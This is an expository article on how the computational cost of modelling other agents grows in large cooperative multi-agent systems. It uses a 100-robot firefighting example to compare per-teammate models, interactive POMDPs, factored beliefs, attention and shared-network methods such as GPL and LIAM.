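# The cost of modelling every other agent in large multi-agent systems, and grouping as a way to reduce it

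## What it means for an agent to model its teammates

A multi-agent system is a set of robots or computer programs that act in the same environment, so that what each achieves depends partly on what the others do. Examples include warehouse robots from different makers and cars at a junction. An agent can often act better if it predicts the others. An agent model is whatever it uses to predict another agent's actions, goals or beliefs. The most obvious approach is to keep a separate model of each teammate and update it as the work goes on (per-teammate modelling). This is practical with two or three teammates, but with a hundred the models require a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need less.

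### Agents, observations and policies

At each step, an agent receives an observation that usually shows only part of the world's state and may be wrong. It then chooses an action using its policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Most policies use the whole history of observations, because a policy that reacts only to the latest one can do arbitrarily worse, as Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. The joint action is the list of actions that all agents take at one step. In a cooperative task, the state and the joint action together determine what happens next and the reward that the whole team shares.

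A team of 100 firefighting robots faces three fires. At each step, a robot can go to one of the fires or recharge its suppressant, which gives it four possible actions. The robots have no radio, and smoke hides most of them from one another. Every robot can reach every fire, so each robot's neighbourhood (the other agents whose actions can affect it soon enough to matter) consists of all 99 others. Each robot has to predict what the others will do before deciding where to go.

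The set-up is a larger, simpler version of a simulation with up to 50 agents from Eck, Shah and colleagues' *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019). Under the simulation's rules, agents benefit from predicting what their teammates will do. A small fire shrinks only if at least 10 agents fight it together, a large one needs 20 and a huge one 30. Putting them out earns the team 20, 40 or 60 points respectively, but an agent loses 100 points of its own if it fights a fire that is already out or turns up with an empty tank.

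If a central controller could command all 100 robots, it would choose the best joint action, and no robot would need to predict another. Central control requires fast and reliable communication, which a wildfire may well have destroyed. Without it, each robot chooses its own action, and how good that action is depends on what the other 99 robots choose. The robot can't see those choices in time or change them.

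Suppose, for simplicity, that robots beyond the thirtieth add nothing at the huge fire. One robot's trip then matters only if exactly 29 others go. If each of the other 99 goes independently with probability 0.3, the chance of this is about 9 per cent. If the probability is really 0.2, the chance is below 1 per cent, and the robot should probably be at the fire that needs 20. A modest error in predicting the other robots therefore changes the value of the trip roughly tenfold.

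### One modelling step

One long-established way to obtain such probabilities starts from types. A type is a class of agents with the same abilities and preferences (also called a "frame" in the planning literature), and the modelling agent assigns each type a policy that its members are likely to follow. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) uses "type" more narrowly, for a complete specification of behaviour. The modelling agent does not know a given teammate's type, so it holds a belief in the technical sense, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe.

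Say there are two types of robot, one that usually heads for the nearest fire and one that usually heads for the largest. For one teammate, fire A is the nearest and fire C is the largest. The observing robot does not know which type this teammate is, so it starts with a belief of 0.5 in each.

| Teammate's action | Probability if "nearest first" | Probability if "largest first" | Prediction at the start | Prediction after one sighting at C |
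|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.175 |
| Go to B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Go to C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Recharge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The smoke then clears briefly and the observing robot sees the teammate heading for C. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies its old belief in each type by the probability of the observed action under that type, then divides by the total so the beliefs sum to one. Its belief in "largest first" becomes 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875. Its next prediction is the average of the two policies, weighted by the new beliefs, which gives C a probability of 0.625. A second sighting at C would raise the belief in "largest first" to 0.98. The main advantage of types is this speed, since an agent that had to learn a teammate's policy from nothing would need far more sightings before its predictions were useful.

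The robot then does the same for the other 98 and chooses its own action. It can add up the predictions and compare the four options, as above, but fires last more than one step, and a good choice now may leave the tank empty later. Planners therefore often simulate many futures. In each one, they draw an action for every modelled teammate from its model, work out what happens to the fires, and repeat this for several steps. The robot takes the action with the best average result.

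Through smoke the robot may see no teammate at all and have to infer what its teammates did from the fires. If a huge fire shrank, for example, at least 30 robots must have been fighting it. The list of types may also be incomplete. Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list, so if a teammate is broken and drives about at random, the belief can still settle firmly on one of the two listed types, with no sign that both are wrong. Albrecht and Stone describe statistical tests that can supplement Bayes' rule by rejecting a bad model outright. The arithmetic above also treats the 99 teammates' choices as independent. Choices made under a joint plan are not independent, which is one reason to use group models, in which a single model represents several agents.

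Teammates may also be predicting each other. A model of a teammate that contains models of other agents is nested, and the modelling agent must solve the inner models before it can use the outer one. Planners stop the nesting at a fixed depth. Eck and colleagues had each agent model its teammates as planning ahead on the assumption that everyone else acts at random. Much deeper nesting may help little. Albrecht and Stone cite an analysis of human play in which people reasoned about one and a half levels deep on average.

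### Training together and working with strangers

The policies in the table were simply assumed. In practice, a programmer may write policies by hand, but most recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. When several agents learn in the same environment, this is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

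The most common arrangement for teams is central training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use the true state, all agents' observations and even their policies. Afterwards each agent acts on its own information only. Many such methods train a "critic", a network that estimates how well things are going for the team. The critic can take the joint action as input because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, it is not used after training. Amato remarks that the idea has never had a formal definition, and counts as central anything that the agents will lack when they act. In the firefighting example, all 100 robots would practise together before the fire season. Each robot's policy would then already be adjusted to the others' habits, so much of the predicting would be done before the season began.

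Habits of this kind do not transfer well, because teams that train together tend to settle on arbitrary conventions and often do badly with a newcomer who has learned different ones. Ad hoc teamwork is the study of how to cooperate with teammates one has not trained with or agreed a plan with. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define it by three assumptions: the agents could not coordinate beforehand, the learner cannot change its teammates' policies, and all the agents share an objective, though some may also have private aims. Their example is a pick-up football match among strangers, where a player may guess that a fast teammate is a good striker and play accordingly. If the 100 robots belong to five fire services that have never met, each robot faces this problem.

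A team that trained together can build its agent model once, while an agent in ad hoc teamwork has to form one on the spot. Most experiments in ad hoc teamwork are easier than the name suggests. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the teammates mostly differ only in the style of their policies, and nearly all the work gives everyone the same reward.

### Explicit and implicit models

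The belief over types is an explicit model. It takes in an observed history and returns a prediction, and a programmer can read it or use it with a different planner. More recent methods often replace the fixed list of types with a neural network encoder that compresses what the agent has seen of a teammate into a short vector of numbers. These models are harder to read but still explicit, because a dedicated part of the system describes the teammate, usually with its own training objective.

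An implicit model has no such part. The agent learns to act well, and any knowledge of the partner that this requires ends up somewhere inside the network. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for this knowledge in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and serve soup, and trained a recurrent network (one with a memory that carries over from step to step) on the shared reward alone. The partners varied in how fast they could do each of two jobs, and the learner could decide which job its partner did. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the partner's speeds from the network's memory. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of a game and improved as it went on, so the network was learning its partner's abilities from experience. When the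 learner had no say over the partner's job, and so could do little with this information, its memory held much less about the partner, less even than the memory of a learner that had only ever met one partner.

A dedicated model of the teammate helps in some tasks and not in others. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, compared a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, with two extensions of it, LIAM and MeLIBA, that infer a compact description of the teammate and feed it to the policy. All three had the same amount of training experience, and each had its settings tuned separately. The three scored about the same on a grid game about gathering food, and the two modelling methods did markedly worse than plain PPO on a small version of the card game Hanabi. Modelling helped only in Overcooked, where MeLIBA clearly beat the other two and LIAM beat PPO on one of the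 two kitchen layouts. This is probably because Overcooked has roles. If one cook fetches onions, the other should deliver dishes, so the best reply changes sharply with the partner. Where plain PPO already learns what it needs, a second training objective can interfere with learning.

That explanation is a hypothesis, though it fits the results of Mon-Williams and colleagues well. Firefighting with thresholds seems closer to Overcooked than to gathering food, since where a robot should go depends heavily on where the others are going. But both studies paired the learner with a single partner, so they provide some evidence of how useful a model is and very little about whether a memory large enough for one partner is large enough for 99.

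### Four kinds of cost

Researchers were late to consider how much computation it takes to model other agents. The literature goes back at least to 1951 and "fictitious play", in which each player models the other by counting how often it has made each move. In a survey finished in 2017, Albrecht and Stone sorted the work since then into seven families of methods and gave computational efficiency one paragraph among their open problems. They noted that modelling usually gets only a small share of an agent's computing power, because perception, communication and planning need the rest, yet efficient implementation had "received relatively little attention". They suggested better data structures, parallel hardware and updates that process only the newest observation. These all reduce the computation needed for each model without reducing the number of models.

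"Expensive" can mean four different things here, and a method that saves on one may spend more on another.

The memory an agent needs depends on how it models its teammates. A belief over two types takes one number per teammate, so only 99 numbers for 99 teammates. A model that records how a teammate acts after each possible run of recent observations can need far more. If it looks back over ten observations with four possible values each, it may need about a million entries for one teammate and a hundred million for 99.

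Computation per decision is the number of operations an agent performs between observing and acting. Planning usually takes more of these operations than updating beliefs, because every simulated future needs an action from every modelled teammate at every step. A robot that models 99 teammates and simulates 1,000 futures of ten steps each must sample 990,000 teammate actions to choose one move.

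Training data is the experience an agent needs to build good models. In the *JaxAHT* benchmark, a learner that faced ready-made teammates trained for 30 million steps, or 60 million on a kitchen layout where learning was slower. Methods that also had to produce the teammates took 195 million and 390 million. Observations of a new teammate during the task also count as training data, and they are often scarcer, since a robot fighting a fire has little time to collect them.

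Decision time is how long the agent has before it must act. It differs from computation because hardware can run many operations in parallel. The same 3 million steps of LIAM training took 40 minutes in an older implementation and 8 minutes in *JaxAHT*, on the same graphics card. A robot in a fire has only the processor it carries, and it must act by a deadline. Eck and colleagues gave their planner 5 seconds per decision in most settings and 20 in the most complex one. Under a fixed limit, the longer the planner simulates teammates, the fewer futures it can examine, so a more complete set of models can lead to a worse decision.

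## How the cost grows with the number of agents and objects

A robot that separately models each of its 99 teammates does about 99 times the modelling work of a robot with one teammate. The work grows linearly, so doubling the team roughly doubles it. Parallel hardware can do some of this work simultaneously, because the robot can update its model of each teammate independently.

Each of the 100 robots models the other 99, so the team keeps 100 × 99 = 9,900 models. A robot with its own processor runs only its own 99. In training, one machine usually simulates the whole team, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of models that machine runs. Nesting multiplies the work inside each robot. If every modelled teammate also models its own 99 others, the robot needs another 99 × 99 = 9,801 models at the second level, and a third level adds 970,299.

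The number of joint actions grows faster still. If 99 teammates each have four possible actions, there are 4⁹⁹ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

| Quantity | Formula for n robots | 10 robots | 100 robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models one robot keeps | n − 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Models across the team | n(n − 1) | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
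| Second-level models in one robot | (n − 1)² | 81 | 9,801 | 998,001 |
| Joint actions of the other robots | 4ⁿ⁻¹ | 262,144 | 4 × 10⁵⁹ | 3 × 10⁶⁰¹ |

A robot has to go through all these joint actions only if it needs an exact answer and the outcome may depend on which robot goes where. In the firefighting example, only the number of robots at each fire matters, and planners that count agents use this fact. A fully general planner cannot rely on it and needs a separate entry for the result of every joint action.

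Planning centrally before the task begins does not remove the problem. Researchers usually describe this kind of planning as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which the team shares one reward, each agent acts on its own observations, and the planner looks for the best combination of policies. In a task with three steps and two possible observations after each action, a robot's policy has to name one of four actions for each of seven situations. That gives 4⁷ = 16,384 policies for one robot and about 10⁴²¹ combinations for 100. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this exponential growth as the reason that Dec-POMDPs are hard to solve optimally. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, address the same difficulty and avoid it only for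 teams in which many agents are interchangeable.

If all agents always share their observations and past actions, they can hold a common belief, and each can learn its own policy from the shared history without listing joint actions. But this history contains every agent's observations, so it becomes the bottleneck.

### The interactive POMDP

The interactive POMDP is the best-known formal account of an agent that models others. It extends the POMDP, which describes a single agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. A POMDP consists of a set of states S, the agent's actions, the probability of each next state, the possible observations and their probabilities, and a reward. The agent holds a belief over S and updates it after every action and observation.

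An ordinary POMDP can represent other agents only as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, show the drawback with a game that has a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the correct side 85 per cent of the time. When a second player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. A player who treats the other as noise has to assume that the tiger may have moved at any turn, so two consecutive growls from the left are weaker evidence than they would be for someone playing alone. A player with a model of the other can work out when a door has probably opened, and can also listen for the door's creak. This player's plans are never worse than those of the player who assumes noise, and are usually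 better.

To allow this, the interactive POMDP puts the other agents' models into the state. For a robot with 99 teammates, the interactive state space is

IS = S × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₉₉

where Mⱼ is the set of candidate models of teammate j. Some candidates are simple rules, such as a finite-state machine. Others consist of a type and a belief, and assume that the teammate chooses the best action given that belief. No agent can observe another's model or change it directly. It can only influence another agent's belief by changing what that agent sees.

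Suppose the robot takes action a₀ and then observes o₀. For a single teammate, its new belief that the state is s′ and the teammate's model is m′ is proportional to

Σ₍ₛ,ₘ₎ b(s, m) Σₐ P(a | m) × T(s′ | s, a₀, a) × O₀(o₀ | s′, a₀, a) × Σₒ O(o | s′, a₀, a) × [m becomes m′ after a and o]

The robot starts from its old belief b in each earlier state s and model m. It multiplies this by the probability P that a teammate with model m took action a, the probability T that the two actions led to s′, and the probability O₀ of the robot's own observation. The last sum covers everything the teammate may have observed, because a new observation changes the teammate's belief and therefore its model. The bracket equals 1 if the teammate's action and observation turn m into m′, and 0 otherwise.

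That last sum adds candidates as time passes. Suppose the robot is sure that a teammate goes to the nearest fire. Fire A was the nearest but has just gone out, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the teammate saw this through the smoke. The robot now needs two candidates instead of one: a teammate that knows A is out, with probability 0.8, and a teammate still on its way there, with probability 0.2. If there are two possible observations at every step, one candidate can become 1,024 after ten steps. Two types for each of 99 teammates would then produce about 200,000 candidates, even if the robot tracks each teammate separately. Planners often prevent this growth by representing each teammate as a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of internal states.

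Nesting increases the number of planning problems. An agent at level 0 treats everyone else as noise and solves an ordinary POMDP. An agent at level 1 models others as level-0 agents, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite level because unlimited nesting is not computable in general. With one other agent and M candidate models per level, solving a problem nested l levels deep is equivalent to solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. A robot with 99 teammates and two candidates for each has 198 models at the first level below its own and 198² = 39,204 at the next. Each candidate that plans for itself is also hard to solve, since no algorithm can solve all POMDPs with an unlimited horizon.

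Sampling reduces the work at each level of nested beliefs, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of levels. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) replace the exact belief with a set of samples, each holding a possible state and a possible model of the other agent. The method moves every sample forward one step, weights it by how probable it makes the new observation, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. The model in each sample contains another belief, which needs its own set of samples. With 100 samples per belief, the second level has 10,000 samples and the third has a million.

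*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to nest models with less computation. It assumes that level-0 agents act at random and that each higher level gives the best reply to the levels below. The levels form a single sequence, so the solution for one level can be reused wherever the next level needs it, and an agent that places itself at level K solves a number of planning problems proportional to K. This reduction depends on every agent seeing the full state, which leaves no private beliefs to track. The framework has no published experiments. Each planning problem also still averages over the joint actions of all the other agents. With 99 others and four actions each, that sum has 4⁹⁹ terms, and neither shallower nor more efficient nesting reduces it.

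### Joint and factored beliefs

Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2017), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Anonymity in Agent Populations*, call the exponential growth with team size the "curse of many agents". *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) had already listed three other difficulties: the size of the belief space, the number of possible futures (the "curse of history"), and nested reasoning.

The curse of many agents is easiest to see in the size of a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of a physical state and one model for each teammate. If each teammate has two candidate models, a robot with 99 teammates needs 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, numbers for each physical state. With 30 teammates it needs about a billion numbers per physical state, which take up 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Sonu and colleagues similarly estimate that a joint belief takes many gigabytes once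 there are more than 30 other agents.

A factored belief stores a separate distribution for each teammate:

P(s, m₁, …, m₉₉) ≈ P(s) × P(m₁ | s) × P(m₂ | s) × … × P(m₉₉ | s)

This takes 2 × 99 = 198 numbers per physical state, plus the probability of the state. The formula assumes that the teammates' models are independent given the physical state, meaning that once the robot knows the state of the fires, it learns nothing about one teammate's model from another's.

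This assumption fails when agents share a plan, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose 20 robots from one fire service will either all go to the large fire, which needs 20, or all go elsewhere, and the observing robot considers the two equally likely. A joint belief can represent this exactly, and gives a probability of one half that all 20 arrive. A factored belief records only that each robot goes with probability 0.5. It correctly predicts ten robots on average, but puts the chance that all 20 arrive at about one in a million, which would badly mislead a robot deciding whether that fire needs help. Sonu and colleagues suggest adding models that predict several agents' joint behaviour.

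The robots' choices can be slightly dependent even without a plan. If the huge fire shrinks, at least 30 robots must have been there, so learning that one robot stayed away makes it slightly more likely that each of the others went. With 99 teammates, the effect is probably small enough to ignore.

Factoring by itself saves memory but not much time. The robot can first average over each teammate's candidate models, which takes only 198 terms per state. But to predict the next state, it must still sum over the 4⁹⁹ joint actions if the outcome can depend on who does what.

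### How far exact planning got

Sonu and colleagues reported that, as far as they knew, no earlier interactive POMDP planner had handled more than five agents in total, and those solutions were good but not exact. As a baseline, they ran an exact planner that uses no shortcuts on two simulated problems. In one, police decide where to send two riot troops among three protest sites. In the other, a traffic system sets the red lights that feed a busy junction. The other agents are protesters or vehicles, each with four possible actions. The planning times in seconds were as follows.

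| Other agents | Protest, 2 steps ahead | Protest, 3 steps ahead | Traffic, 2 steps ahead | Traffic, 3 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| 4 | 39 | 223 | 32 | 328 |
| 5 | 603 | 2,480 | 449 | 26,970 |

Adding a fifth protester made two-step planning about 15 times slower. If each further protester slowed it by the same factor, planning for ten would take about 15 years. The experiments ran on a modest machine with 4 gigabytes of memory, but because the growth is exponential, a computer 100 times faster could handle fewer than two more protesters in the same time. Changing the representation helps much more. The many-agent interactive POMDP, which counts how many agents take each action, solved the two-step problem with five protesters in 0.6 seconds and got the same expected value.

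Planning further ahead also takes more computation. In the protest problem, the police have nine actions and eight possible observations, so each extra step of planning multiplies the number of beliefs to examine by 72, however many protesters there are. Each belief requires an update, which takes longer with more protesters, so the total update time is the number of beliefs multiplied by the time per update.

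### Why linear growth still hurts

A planner that simulates futures avoids the exponential sum, because each future needs only 99 draws per step. For a given spread of outcomes, the error of the average result shrinks with the square root of the number of futures, regardless of the number of agents. The computation needed to model each teammate separately then grows linearly with the number of teammates, and the deadline determines whether the robot has time for it.

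If drawing one teammate's action takes 10 microseconds, simulating a ten-step future with 99 teammates takes 9.9 milliseconds. In the 5 seconds that Eck and colleagues allowed for most decisions, the robot can simulate about 505 futures, or 126 for each of its four options. If it modelled only ten teammates, it could simulate 5,000, or 1,250 per option.

Whether 126 futures are enough depends on how close the options are. A trip to the huge fire changes the outcome only when exactly 29 others go, which happens at most about 9 per cent of the time, so the trip is worth at most about 5 of the 60 points available. In any single future, the score differs by 60 points depending on whether the fire goes out. If it goes out in about half of the futures, the standard deviation is 30 points. With 126 futures per option, the estimated difference between two options has a standard error of about 3.8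 points, and the robot would rank two options that are 5 points apart wrongly about one time in eleven. With 1,250 futures, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the robot would almost never make this mistake.

The robot that models only ten teammates still has to guess what the other 89 will do, and simulating more futures cannot correct a bad guess. Modelling fewer teammates therefore causes systematic error, while modelling all of them under a deadline causes random error. Eck and colleagues derive bounds on the systematic error for a planner that models a sample of its neighbours. The deadline matters more when each prediction takes longer, and a language model may need seconds for a prediction that a simple policy makes in microseconds.

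On a simulated traffic-control task, *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (2020) compared planning with a simulator of the entire environment and planning with a faster, less accurate one that models only the part of the world that matters most to the agent. A recurrent network, trained beforehand on data from the full simulator, predicts how the rest of the world will affect that part. Planning with the faster simulator gave better results, especially when there was little time per step. With a perfect predictor, the faster simulator would lose no accuracy, according to *Online Planning in POMDPs with Self-Improving Simulators* (2022), but computing one is generally intractable. The traffic experiments simplified everything outside the agent's surroundings, not teammates in particular, so they support the general trade-off between speed and accuracy more than any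 specific number of teammates to model.

### The cost of objects

A robot has to track fires, vehicles, buildings and people as well as its teammates, and in an exact planner these enlarge the set of physical states. The protest problem has three sites, each at low, medium or high intensity, which gives 3³ = 27 states. Even without counting protesters, ten such sites would give 59,049 states and 50 sites about 7 × 10²³.

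Neural networks avoid listing every state, but many have a fixed number of inputs. A network with slots for 99 teammates and three fires cannot accept a fourth fire. The same 99 teammates can also fill their slots in 99! orders, about 10¹⁵⁶, and an ordinary network has to learn from experience that the order makes no difference. *SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) describes this as a waste of training data that gets worse as teams grow.

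Attention solves both problems. An attention layer turns each entity into a vector and computes from it a query, a key and a value. It compares one entity's query with the keys of all entities, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. The average does not depend on the order of the entities and works for any number of them. *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied attention to QMIX, a widely used method that scores each agent's actions and combines the scores into a score for the team. Standard QMIX assumes a fixed number of entities in three places, and attention removes the assumption from all three. The modified network receives one row of numbers per entity and a table of ones and zeros that marks which entities each agent can see.

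In full self-attention, every entity has a query, so n entities require n² comparisons. If the firefighting scene contains 100 robots, three fires and 47 vehicles, buildings and people, one layer compares 150 × 150 = 22,500 pairs. With 300 entities, it would compare 90,000. For a single decision with 64 numbers per vector, 22,500 comparisons take about 1.4 million multiplications, which a small processor can do in a fraction of a second.

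The amount of computation becomes a serious problem during training, because one machine runs the network for every robot at every step. For 100 robots, a layer makes 2.25 million comparisons per step, or about 29 billion for a batch of 128 practice runs of 100 steps each.

An agent can avoid most of these comparisons by using only its own query, so that it compares itself with each of the 150 entities but doesn't compare the others with one another. *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) did this separately for each entity type, producing a summary vector for each and joining the summaries. Park and colleagues use a single query over all n entities, which reduces the computation from O(n²d) to O(nd), where d is the length of each vector. They call the growth of full attention "exponential", but their formula is quadratic.

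Their tests used SMACv2, a benchmark built on the video game StarCraft II, where two teams of units fight. In battles of five against five, they changed only the attention layer, and the single query learned better than full self-attention with much less computation. In battles of 20 against 20, UPDeT, an older method built on full self-attention, did far worse than theirs despite having 3.4 times as many parameters. UPDeT also differs in other ways, so the five-against-five comparison better isolates the effect of the attention layer.

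Memory still limited the larger battles, so Park and colleagues cut the training batch from 128 to 32 and then to 10 as the battles grew from 10 entities to 20 and 40. Those cuts are close to what a quadratic cost would require. Using a single attention query per agent does not remove the quadratic cost, because twice as many agents each process twice as many entities. If each agent runs full self-attention over the entities, the team's total cost is cubic.

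Using a single query also removes the direct comparisons among the other agents and objects. A robot estimating whether 29 others will reach the huge fire benefits from knowing how close each teammate is to it. Full attention compares each teammate with each fire directly, but with one query the robot compares only itself with the others, and the network has to recover the remaining relations in some other way. This may matter less in StarCraft, where an agent mostly needs to decide which enemy to attack, than in tasks that depend on how the rest of the team has spread out.

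### A training signal that grows with the team

Some recent methods for training teams simulate teammates' futures to calculate the reward itself. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an extra reward during training for actions that change what happens to its teammates. It replaces an agent's action with K alternatives while keeping the other agents' actions the same. A learned model of the environment then predicts H steps ahead for the original action and each alternative, with all agents following their current policies after the first step. The extra reward increases with the average difference between the teammates' predicted futures. MAGIC reduces this reward when the team's result was worse than expected, so that agents do not learn to get in each other's way.

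Yu and colleagues put the computation at O(BNKH) steps of the learned model, for B sampled moments and N agents. With their main settings, K = 64 and H = 3, a team of five needs 960 steps for each sampled moment and a team of 100 needs 19,200. The number of steps grows linearly with the size of the team, but each step also takes more computation, because every agent has to choose an action in every simulated branch after the first step. This takes 3,200 choices per sampled moment for five agents and 1.28 million for 100, so a team 20 times as large makes 400 times as many choices.

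For small teams, training with MAGIC took only about 10 per cent longer than with SCIC, an earlier method that looks only one step ahead. The agents do not use MAGIC after training, so it adds no computation when they act. Across six StarCraft maps, the average win rate was 86.0 per cent with MAGIC and 78.1 per cent with SCIC. On three of the maps, MAGIC's average win rate rose from 82.5 per cent when it simulated one step ahead to 88.8 per cent with three steps, but fell to 68.2 per cent with ten, because the learned model's errors accumulated until its predictions no longer distinguished important actions from unimportant ones.

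For very large teams, Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the reward for a sample of agents at a time, or comparing futures only for teammates in an agent's neighbourhood. They used neither shortcut in their main experiments. Their particle-world tasks, which are simple simulations of moving points, had five learning agents, plus one check with ten, so the 10 per cent overhead is weak evidence of the overhead for a team of 100.

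## Sharing one model across all teammates

A robot that keeps a separate neural network for each of its 99 teammates has to store 99 sets of weights, and each network learns only from data on the teammate it models. Much of this learning is duplicated, because every network has to learn separately that robots avoid fires that are already out and recharge when their tanks are empty. Parameter sharing removes the duplication by using one set of weights for all teammates.

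A robot can use a shared network in two ways. It can run the network once per teammate, which takes 99 runs per decision and gives 99 predictions. The weights take up the same memory however large the team is, and every teammate's behaviour helps train all the weights, so a larger team does not need more training data. Alternatively, the robot can run a network once, on its own observations, to get a single vector that summarises the whole team. The computation per decision then doesn't grow with the team either, but no part of the vector belongs to a particular teammate, so the robot may be unable to tell them apart.

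| Approach, for 99 teammates | Networks stored | Runs per decision | Teammates that train each network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network for each teammate | 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 predictions |
| One shared network, run per teammate | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 predictions |
| One network for each of five clusters | 5 | 99 | about 20 | 99 predictions |
| One summary of the team | 1 | 1 | 99 | one vector |

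If an agent models 99 teammates with a separate network of 100,000 weights for each, it must store 9.9 million numbers. With one shared network, it stores 100,000, plus a short memory of each teammate's behaviour so far. At 100 numbers per teammate, these memories add only 9,900.

On parallel hardware, the 99 runs need not take 99 times as long as one. In *JaxAHT*, training ten copies of LIAM at once took only about one and a half times as long as training one. A robot with a small processor will gain less from parallel runs.

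### Running one network for each teammate

*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) presents GPL, a three-part method for open teams, in which agents join and leave without notice. GPL trains one learner, which can see the whole state and its teammates' past actions but not their types.

The first infers what each teammate is like. At every step, a recurrent network takes the state and some information about one teammate as input and updates a fixed-length vector for that teammate. The network uses the same weights for every teammate but keeps a separate vector for each. The vector serves as a belief over types, without requiring a list of types beforehand. In *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), the learner deletes a teammate's vector when that teammate leaves and starts each newcomer with a vector of zeros.

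The second part predicts actions with a graph neural network, which treats each agent as a node and passes information along the links between nodes. The prediction for one robot can therefore depend on who else is there. A final shared layer turns each node into a probability for each action. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actions the teammates took. GPL multiplies the individual probabilities to get the probability of a joint action, so it can represent robots that react to one another's types, but not robots that choose a fire at random as a group.

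The third part estimates how much reward the learner can expect if every agent takes a given action. It assumes that this value is a sum of terms for single agents and pairs of agents:

Q(a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

One shared network produces the terms for single agents, and another produces the terms for pairs. In the Q-learning version, training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and a target, which is the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the best next action.

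To choose its own action, the learner averages Q over what its teammates will probably do. Each term in the sum above involves at most two agents, so the learner can average the terms separately. Without the sum, the average would have 4⁹⁹ terms for each of the learner's four options. Instead there are roughly 80,000 terms in total, made up of 16 action combinations for each of the 4,851 pairs of teammates and about 2,000 others. Most of these don't affect the choice, because the terms that leave out the learner's own action are the same for all four options. The learner needs those terms only for the value estimates used in training.

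GPL's computation grows quadratically with the number of agents rather than exponentially, but this is still faster than the linear growth of running a simple network once per teammate. Its graph network also links every pair of agents, which makes 4,950 links for 100 robots.

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL on level-based foraging (a food-gathering grid game also used in *JaxAHT*), a hunting game and a fort-defence game. GPL earned significantly higher returns than the alternatives in most tasks, and performed better with team sizes not seen in training. One of the alternatives received the same kind of action predictions as an extra input to its policy, so good predictions alone do not explain the result. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), a longer account of the method, attributes part of the advantage to the value estimates. Because the learner estimates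 the value of its teammates' actions, it can pick up useful behaviour from them. Sharing helps because the same weights score the teammates' actions and the learner's own.

### Summarising the whole team in one vector

GPL's learner has to see what its teammates do, but the firefighting robots usually cannot. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) removed this requirement with LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling). LIAM treats all the other agents as one combined agent, whose observation and action are their observations and actions joined together.

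At each step, a recurrent encoder reads the learner's own latest observation and previous action, and produces a vector z. During training, a second network, the decoder, receives only z and tries to reconstruct what the other agents saw and did at that step. The loss, averaged over the H steps of an episode, is

L = (1/H) Σₜ [ (ôₜ − oₜ)² − log P(aₜ | zₜ) ]

where oₜ is what the others observed, ôₜ is the decoder's reconstruction of it, and P(aₜ | zₜ) is the probability that the decoder gave to their actions. The decoder can only do well if z contains information about the others, so the encoder learns to infer it from what the learner can see. The policy receives z along with the learner's own observation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it at the same time. The policy's errors do not change the encoder.

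After training, the learner saves computation by discarding the decoder and keeping only the encoder, which runs once per step. The decoder's output still grows linearly with the number of teammates (99 teammates with four actions each need 396 probabilities, plus their reconstructed observations), but this computation happens only during training. The encoder's input may also get longer if the robot can see more teammates.

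Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM against ten fixed policies in each of three small environments. The same learning algorithm generally got higher returns with LIAM than without it, and sometimes came close to a version that could see everything the other agents saw and did. In the largest environment, the learner was prey fleeing three predators. The experiments show that a single vector can describe up to three other agents, but not how well it would describe 99.

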